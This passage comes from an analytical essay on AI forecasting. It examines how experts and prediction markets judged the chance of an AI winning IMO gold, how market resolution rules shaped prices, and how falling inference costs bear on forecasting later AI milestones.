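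The result is even weaker evidence about calibration, which is whether events that someone calls 8% likely happen about 8% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of 12 independent events an 8% chance has a 63% chance of seeing at least one happen. We also can't observe the true chance of a gold medal as it stood in 2022. If it was below 12%, Christiano's number was closer than Yudkowsky's, even though he lost.

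### A tournament of experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked more people. It brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
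|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Average over four AI benchmarks | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast receives a penalty of 5.4 bits on the logarithmic score, compared with 3.5 for the experts' forecast. The gap on the Brier score is only 0.12 because it penalizes extreme confidence much less.

The superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions with known outcomes, which covered weapons and energy as well as AI. But the superforecasters seem to have had particular trouble with AI. Steinhardt points out that their first forecasts for the 2024 MATH score had a 95th percentile of just 55%, because they didn't know that Minerva had already scored 50%. He suggests that they may have run out of time, and that the experts may have heard of the result sooner.

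### Market prices before July 2025

Prices on Manifold swung widely. In 2022 a trader bet the price of the Christiano–Yudkowsky market down from 58% to 40%, still far above either man's forecast. The price was about 69% after AlphaProof's silver-medal score in July 2024. Later, when OpenAI's o1 models were new, a trader in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* called the jump to 85% a "pretty crazy vibeshift".

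Optimism faded as the 2025 contest approached. Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which covered only that year, fell from 77% at 52 traders to 52% at 216 and 43% at 329. One observer recalled odds of 50% a week before the announcements and about 26% shortly before them, when no company had said it was making an attempt. OpenAI's announcement sent the Christiano–Yudkowsky market to 93%.

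Those prices depended not only on the models' mathematical ability but also on whether a lab would enter, succeed within the time limit and announce its result. One Manifold trader said in a discussion that his main uncertainties were whether top companies would invest in the contest and whether the organisers would choose problems that are hard for AI. Someone who was confident that the models were good enough could therefore still have sold at 50%.

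Wording affected prices too. One trader noticed that real-money markets were near 30% while Manifold was near 70%, and another guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source AI. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* did rely on the IMO Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets for verification. The Grand Challenge required entrants to release their AI before the first day of the contest. XTX Markets is a trading firm that funds a prize for AI mathematics.

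### One event, several answers

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted detailed rules in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* for deciding whether he had lost:

- **Language.** Proofs could be formal or in ordinary prose, and people could translate the problems into a formal language if the translation didn't make them easier.
- **Time.** The system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours.
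- **Selection.** It could generate many proofs but had to choose one for grading. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best.
- **Grading.** Only complete solutions counted. Christiano expected companies to grade their own work and would accept any defensible result.
- **Release.** The AI had to exist before the contest, but nobody outside the company needed access to it.

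OpenAI's result met these conditions on the company's own account, although the IMO hadn't graded it and the public couldn't use the model. Other questions had stricter conditions, and the same contest gave them different answers:

| Question | Condition that mattered | After the July 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, gold by the end of 2025 | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | Yes |
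| Manifold, publicly accessible AI | Outsiders can run the model | No |
| Polymarket, gold in 2025 | Grand Challenge or XTX prize confirms a win | "Yes" shares traded at 0.1 cents |
| Metaculus, open-source AI | The AI is open source | Still open |

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to no on 29 July because no public model came close to gold in MathArena's tests. A trader objected that Huang and Yang had just reported five solutions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The market's creator replied that the prompts had given the model hints, and that people who already know the solutions can easily pass on information unintentionally. Huang and Yang later got the same five solutions without the hints, so the decision was reasonable on that week's evidence but would be harder to defend now.

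The Polymarket question had narrower rules than its headline suggested. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* lists 929 traders and about a million dollars in volume. Most readers would think the headline condition, that "any AI gets a gold medal", had been met. But the rules named the Grand Challenge and the XTX prize as the only sources for resolving the question, and neither had declared a winner. A price near zero correctly forecast how the question would resolve under those rules, but anyone who read it as a forecast of AI's ability would have been misled.

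Metaculus had several versions of the question at once. Its page *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) showed forecasts of January 2026 for a publicly available language model winning gold and June 2026 for an open-source AI. For the prize itself, the largest share of the forecast, 36%, went to 2028 or later. None of these dates is a general forecast of when AI would be good enough to win gold.

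An earlier forecast in Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had a median of 21 November 2025, which falls between the July 2025 and July 2026 contests. If only new contests counted, the 15 forecasters thought success by July 2025 about as likely as success in July 2026 or later.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

Progress may have been faster than people expected in every field. The tournament supports this, because its participants also gave low probabilities to the scores that language models reached on the MMLU knowledge test and the QuALITY reading comprehension test. Christiano wrote before the 2025 result that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

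He also gave a reason for his low forecast that was unrelated to the speed of AI progress. In 2021, he first thought gold by 2025 was totally out of reach, then raised his estimate the same week after looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a task in his own area, and that wanting to stay consistent had then kept his final estimate too low.

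Underestimating AI progress was less common by 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for the year were basically right on FrontierMath and fairly close on most other benchmarks. Yet the gold-medal markets were still around or below 50% that summer, so general pessimism about AI can't fully explain those odds.

#### Was inference-time compute a surprise?

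In his 2022 post, Christiano discusses investment in theorem proving and the lack of any trend to extrapolate, but he doesn't consider a language model that reasons for hours. This omission is significant because OpenAI's team later put so much emphasis on thinking time.

Other forecasters considered inference-time methods. Steinhardt's reasons for his 2022 forecast included better chains of thought and improvements on majority voting. When he reviewed them a year later, he thought he had been right about most sources of progress but had expected too much of it to happen at inference time rather than in training. The new record came from GPT-4, a larger and better-trained model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on the model's own step-by-step solutions. He guessed that this fine-tuning had improved accuracy, although OpenAI had intended it only to make the format consistent.

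By late 2024, every trader could see that more inference-time compute might be enough for a gold medal. One concluded from o1 that a model needs no special mathematical fine-tuning, only the freedom to spend more time on hard problems. This understated the role of training, since o1 had learned to use that time through reinforcement learning. The rules for the 2025 market explicitly set no limit on computation within the 4.5 hours. Prices still fell, and traders remained unsure how much extra computation would help.

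#### Expecting a formal prover

What the forecasters wrote best supports a third explanation. Christiano wrote that he had mainly been concerned about a traditional automated theorem prover winning gold, probably in a year when the cutoff was 28 points or less. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. He expected machines to solve geometry problems, some inequalities and equations, and the easiest problem of each day, which he estimated would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

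A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest reasoned the same way in 2022. He thought a dedicated program could already solve most IMO geometry problems once someone had translated them into algebra. In a favourable year like 2015, he thought, it might score 35 points even if it made no progress on the hardest problem.

This view was still common in spring 2025. A trader in the market on that year's contest pointed to the language models' poor USAMO scores. Another explained that developers had trained them on problems with short answers, and that the best systems for proofs seemed to be those like AlphaProof. When somebody mentioned Gemini 2.5 Pro's better result, a sceptic replied that the model had been tested two weeks after the exam and hinted at contamination. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham said after the result that he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so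 soon.

People were surprised by the method because they expected a formal system. That expectation explains the low probabilities given to gold less well, because formal systems also solved five problems in 2025, though perhaps not within the students' time limit. A forecaster who ignored language models but correctly judged the progress of formal provers would still have given gold a good chance.

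The mix of problems also helped, since Epoch AI judged only one of them to be beyond existing systems. With another hard problem in the set, both companies might have missed the 35 points needed for gold, and the 8% forecast would have looked reasonable.

### Predictions for 2026

Forecasts made after the 2025 result were more optimistic. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions that the blog's author had published in January. One was that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO, with a probability of about 80%. Several systems then scored 42 out of 42, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.04. The author recalled that several people had called the predictions somewhat too optimistic.

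Traders were about as confident that an AI would win a gold medal, which is an easier target. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows "Yes" shares at 82 cents before the contest, with only $6,000 traded. The rules named the same two sources as in 2025, so the remaining 18 cents may reflect doubt that a win would be confirmed as much as doubt that an AI would achieve one.

Public availability also came roughly when people expected. In July 2025, Wei told people to expect a wait of several months, and a year later they could use Claude Opus 5.

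Forecasts for an open-source AI were close too. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was 12 June 2026 at one point and 15 August 2026 later. NVIDIA's entry officially reached gold level that July. A condition as strict as the Grand Challenge's would also require NVIDIA to have released all three of its checkpoints before the first day of the contest.

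One prediction from 2025 remains untested. The creator of Manifold's public-access market promised to pay "yes" bettors double their lost winnings if a prompting strategy got gold on the 2025 problems and then gold or nearly gold in 2026 with the same prompts and models. He considered this "extraordinarily unlikely". Huang and Yang's published code is an obvious candidate for such a strategy, but the strong results of 2026 came from newer models, so they can't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro with a good prompting loop would have been enough.

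## What the results imply for forecasting other milestones

Most of the olympiad forecasts set no limit on what an attempt could cost. That was reasonable when a model's running cost had little effect on its score. Now a company can often raise a score by spending more on each question, so a milestone has at least two dates, one when somebody reaches it at any price and a later one when an ordinary user can afford it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Few customers would have paid that. A forecast that doesn't specify a budget could refer to either date, and the two can be years apart.

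### What an olympiad score costs

NVIDIA's 2026 entry has the best cost data of any officially graded run. Moshkov and colleagues give the GPU-hours behind each submitted proof, so we can add them up from the cheapest problems to the most expensive:

| Problems | GPU-hours until the submitted proofs were ready | Official points |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 5 | 131 | 21 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 611 | 28 |
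| All six | 1,464 | 30 |

At an assumed rental price of $5 per GPU-hour, the first 21 points cost about $660, the next seven about $2,400, and the last two about $4,300. The whole run, including work that didn't produce a submitted proof, took 4,785 GPU-hours, or about $24,000. Nobody knows in advance which problems will be cheap to solve, so a company couldn't have paid for only the first 21 points. Still, a forecast of "gold at IMO 2026" would have turned out differently for this system with a budget of $3,000 than with one of $8,000.

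The cheapest published runs cost far less, but only AI models graded them. Cline had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 grade each proof with the name of the model that wrote it hidden, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to settle disagreements.

| Model | AI-graded points | Price of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | $1.07 |
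| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | $0.23 |

These prices understate what a user would pay, because Cline made several attempts with every model, kept the best score on each problem, and left the cost of the other attempts out of the table. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K3 scored 42 points instead of 35 on Deedy Das's test, which was also graded by AI agents.

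DeepSeek V4 Flash's 12-cent gold medal is especially sensitive to grading errors. The model solved only three problems completely and got its other nine points from partial credit. NVIDIA's AI graders gave about two points more than the official graders on Problems 3 and 6. The same error would leave DeepSeek V4 Flash with 28 points, one short of gold.

Even if the true costs were a hundred times higher, most of these runs would be cheaper than NVIDIA's. Spending also explains little of the difference in the models' scores, since GLM 5.2 cost about 20 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash and scored nine points lower. Cline says that DeepSeek V4 Flash had no olympiad-specific training after pretraining, but doesn't describe its training data. DeepSeek had already used proof rewards in an earlier general model, so the low price could be due to mathematical training that was a one-time expense.

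The Straits Times reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks from the IMO's own graders, but the accounts of their entries give no costs. The $3 perfect score came from a different system, so a forecaster shouldn't conclude from these results that an official perfect score can be achieved for $3.

Costs per success can also mislead by leaving out failed attempts. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports OpenAI's claim that an internal model solved ten open problems for less than $2,000 each. He points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it tried 100 problems to solve ten, the average cost per solution was up to $20,000.

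### The lag before outsiders can use a model

In 2025, outsiders could not buy access to the models behind the gold-medal scores. A year later, customers could use Claude Opus 5. That suggests a lag of 12 months, but the actual lag may be shorter, because the IMO takes place only once a year and a public model could have reached gold level between contests. The lag nearly disappears if hand-built loops count, because Huang and Yang used one to get five solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public.

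Forecasters predicting public access should therefore allow for up to a year's delay and specify whether users may build their own search procedure. The delay also meant that anyone extrapolating from the public models of spring 2025 was relying on systems well behind the best private ones, which is one reason the July scores were surprising.

### How fast the price falls

Suppose an AI system first solves some task on 1 January 2027, at a cost of $10,000, and the price then falls by a factor of *f* every year. After *t* years it costs 10,000/*f*^*t* dollars. It reaches $10 when *f*^*t* = 1,000, so

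*t* = log 1,000 / log *f*

The answer depends heavily on which published estimate of *f* one uses. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the price per token for models of equal capability fell by only about 40% a year. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate for completed tasks, a factor of about 13 a year, and Cottier and colleagues' range of 9 to 900.

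| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Years from $10,000 to $10 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, per token at equal capability | 1.67× | 13.5 | July 2040 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5× | 4.3 | April 2031 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 10× | 3.0 | January 2030 |
| Emberson and Roodman, per completed task | 13× | 2.7 | September 2029 |
| Cottier and colleagues, fastest case | 900× | 1.0 | January 2028 |

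These estimates measure different things. The price per token doesn't reflect changes in the number of tokens a model needs. At the same price per token, a task costs less if a newer model needs a fifth as many tokens, and more if it reasons for longer. Gundlach and colleagues count the tokens used as well as their price, so their range is a better starting point for this projection.

The difficulty of the task matters too. In the same dataset, the price of the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of the lowest fell by a factor of 1.7. Using the slower rate instead of the faster one moves the $10 date from January 2029 to January 2040. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates for two mathematics tests, a factor of 24.5 a year for MATH-500 and 3.23 for AIME 2024.

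Better AI explains only part of the fall in prices, because cheaper chips and competition between sellers also reduce them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adjusts for chips, uses only models that anyone can run, and estimates that better algorithms cut prices by a factor of 3.22 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75). If only algorithms improved, the $10 date would be 5.9 years away at that rate, or 3.6 to 16 years away across the 90% interval.

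Prices also don't fall smoothly. In Zhu's index, half of the total fall happened in two months of 2025, because better models came on sale at prices close to the old ones. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although its uncertainty allows for a modest decline. The price of a task will probably reach $10 when a particular new model is released, so several months of flat prices beforehand would be weak evidence that it won't.

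Zhu also looked for a fall in the price per completed task and couldn't establish one. This is weak evidence against the faster estimates, because Zhu applied token counts from a single mid-2026 measurement to all the earlier months. Still, it is a reason not to treat a tenfold yearly fall as a law.

Epoch AI is more optimistic and estimates very roughly that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In its example, copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, and $500 two years later at the faster rate. But Epoch AI warns that models below a certain size probably can't have strong general abilities, no matter how well developers train them. If a task needs a model of at least that size, the price could stop falling long before it reaches $10.

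#### New milestones start at higher prices

The best available score gets more expensive to reach over time, even though a given score gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. If later milestones also cost more when first reached, the wait for an affordable version will get longer each time.

Suppose one task is first solved in January 2027 for $10,000 and a harder one in January 2028 for $30,000, and both costs then fall fivefold every year. The first task would cost $10 after about 4.3 years, in April 2031, and the second after about 5.0 years, in December 2032. The gap between the tasks is therefore 20 months at a $10 budget, compared with 12 months between the first solutions, so a trend based on first solutions would overestimate the rate of progress at a fixed budget.

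There is some evidence of this for AI agents, models that use a computer to carry out tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used data from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. He estimated that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute software tasks, but about $120 on two-hour tasks, roughly the same as a human engineer. He concluded that forecasts based on METR's trend need to allow extra time for costs to fall. OpenAI's prices in the data were estimates and could be several times too high, so the rise in hourly cost is more reliable than the dollar figures.

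Comparing AI costs with human costs, as Redwood Research proposes, gives a different result for the IMO. Nine hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour would cost $1,080. NVIDIA's submitted proofs cost nearly seven times that amount at the assumed rental price, and GPT-5.6 Sol's best run cost 0.3% of it. The comparison is crude because few engineers could win a gold medal, but GPT-5.6 Sol's cost is low enough to show that reaching this milestone no longer requires extravagant spending.

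Rising spending explains more of the progress on some tests than on others. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark fixed, improvement on GPQA Diamond slowed to about half its usual rate. Holding cost fixed made much less difference on OTIS Mock AIME, even though Ord had attributed most of one model's gain there to longer reasoning. The findings may differ because Ord counted tokens while Gundlach and colleagues counted dollars, and tokens became cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that reinforcement learning improved mathematical performance without directly raising inference costs. Either way, a forecaster who assumes that mathematical progress will stop when budgets stop growing is probably too pessimistic.

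### How much longer the gains can last

Reasoning models may not keep improving at the same speed. In *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025), Epoch AI expected growth in reasoning training, one source of their progress, to slow soon. o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1 had four months earlier. At that pace, reasoning training compute would grow 1,000-fold a year, while the total compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

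Growth this fast can last only while reasoning training is a small part of total training compute. Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1 as a rough starting point, with an estimated 6 × 10²³ operations of reinforcement learning. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. From these starting points and at those growth rates, reasoning training would catch up with the largest runs in about 11 months, and its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year.

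The essay also gave reasons other than chip supply why progress might slow. Companies might run out of suitable difficult problems, and nobody knew how well reasoning training would carry over to fields where answers are harder to judge. On the other hand, better data and algorithms might have caused most of the earlier gains, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slowed.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same change in costs. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, from 1% to 10% of the compute used in pretraining, adds only about 9% to the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in November 2025 that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 and that its main competitors were close.

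He had estimated from the o1 charts that returns were slow, so he expected another jump or two beyond GPT-5 and then an end to cheap gains from reinforcement learning. He thought most later progress from this approach would have to come from longer and more expensive reasoning.

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI disagreed about how long new abilities would stay expensive. It added that since o3, companies had put much of their effort into applying reinforcement learning to new fields, so models might still have room to improve at mathematics and programming.

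The 2026 results don't show the slowdown so far. Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a capabilities index, whose highest value has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models without reasoning training, it rose by 6 points a year. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

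This evidence doesn't refute Ord, who expected another jump or two. Companies also don't publish enough about their training for anyone to tell whether growth in reinforcement learning has slowed, and better pretraining or algorithms could have made up for any slowdown. The evidence does count against forecasts that assumed a visible slowdown by mid-2026.

An olympiad task that once needed a private model thinking for hours may now cost a few dollars, which supports Epoch AI's view of milestones that AI has already reached. The price drop is also consistent with Ord's concern, which is mainly about new milestones, because the current price of an IMO score does little to predict the cost of the first AI system that can do a month of engineering work.

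### Where similar gains should appear

Other fields should improve at about the same time as mathematics if the gains in mathematics come from general methods, but should lag if the gains come from mathematics-specific training. Transfer experiments on small models gave mixed results, but the scores of the leading models provide another test.

At first sight, models' abilities in different areas seem to be correlated. Zhu fitted a single capability number to each of 782 models, using 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs of possible contamination, but removing them barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998).

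The similarity between the two rankings is much weaker support for general methods than it appears. Both rankings use most of the same scores, so they were bound to be similar. The models also span several years, and a new model usually beats an old one at nearly everything. The ranking would look much the same if companies had improved their models in each field with separate training.

Removing the six benchmarks also changed the distances between models enough to make the estimated fall in prices much smaller. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings doesn't justify claims about levels or increments. A forecaster needs the increments, because knowing that next year's best model at mathematics will also be the best at law doesn't tell us how good it will be at law.

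#### Mathematics beyond olympiads

Progress on FrontierMath was faster than almost any steady trend would predict. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 later scored 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on the three easier tiers combined, while GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. Fable 5's Tier 4 score comes from a revised problem set, but the revision probably doesn't account for most of the improvement over Opus 4.5.

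FrontierMath's problems are much closer to research than the IMO's, so the rise in scores makes it unlikely that developers had trained their models only in contest tricks. But the rise doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because both general reasoning methods and more mathematical training should improve scores on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.

The gains were uneven even within mathematics. The January 2026 version of Deep Think did far better on olympiad proofs than on PhD-level exercises.

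#### Puzzles, physics and agents

The results outside mathematics vary more. ARC Prize runs three generations of the ARC-AGI test. The first two use visual puzzles whose rule the model must infer from examples, and the third uses games whose rules it must discover by playing. These are four models from September 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
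| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.3% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on both sets of puzzles but scored half as high on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also beat Grok 4.7 on the puzzles and lost to it on the games. The software that connects a model to the games can affect its score, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain. Still, a forecast of ARC-AGI-3 scores based on the earlier tests would have been badly wrong, even though the same organisation designed all three tests to measure related abilities.

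Cline's graders gave GPT-5.6 Sol full marks at the 2026 IMO, but in the same month The Aggregate Digest (2026) listed it at only 32.3 on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, and 30.6% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. On both tests, it still scored higher than the models it was compared with.

Low scores in research physics don't prove that training was narrow, since the problems could be harder than those in an olympiad. A better test would be whether a sudden improvement in proofs coincided with equally sudden improvements in other fields. But most of the scores here come from a single point in time. Every leading developer was also training its models in many fields, so simultaneous improvements could come from general methods or from a company buying data for many subjects in the same year.

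I expect the next gains to be broad, but greatest in fields that already have large sets of problems and a reliable way to check solutions.

### When checking costs more than the attempt

Falling inference prices help least with tasks that need an expert to judge the result. Let *a* be the inference cost of one attempt, *h* the cost of checking it, and *p* the probability that it is good enough to use. If attempts are independent and the checker makes no mistakes, the average cost of a usable result is

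(*a* + *h*) / *p*

Suppose an attempt costs $100 and succeeds one time in 20. If checking is automatic and free, a usable result costs $2,000, and a tenfold fall in inference prices reduces that to $200. If an expert has to check each attempt, and the time costs $400, a usable result costs $10,000. The same fall in prices reduces that only to $8,200, and free inference would reduce it to $8,000.

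A forecaster who applied a tenfold yearly decline to that $10,000 would expect it to reach $10 in three years, but the cost would never fall that far unless the model succeeded more often or something cheaper replaced the expert. A more reliable model can also lower the cost by flagging its failed attempts, so that nobody has to read them.

The difficulty of judging work in fields such as strategy or original research also makes it harder to train models for them. Forecasts for these fields should therefore give more weight to progress in judging the work than to the falling price of tokens. An AI judge that closely matched experts' verdicts on new, unpublished work would be a good reason to forecast an earlier date, and a much stronger one than an IMO score, however little the score cost to achieve.
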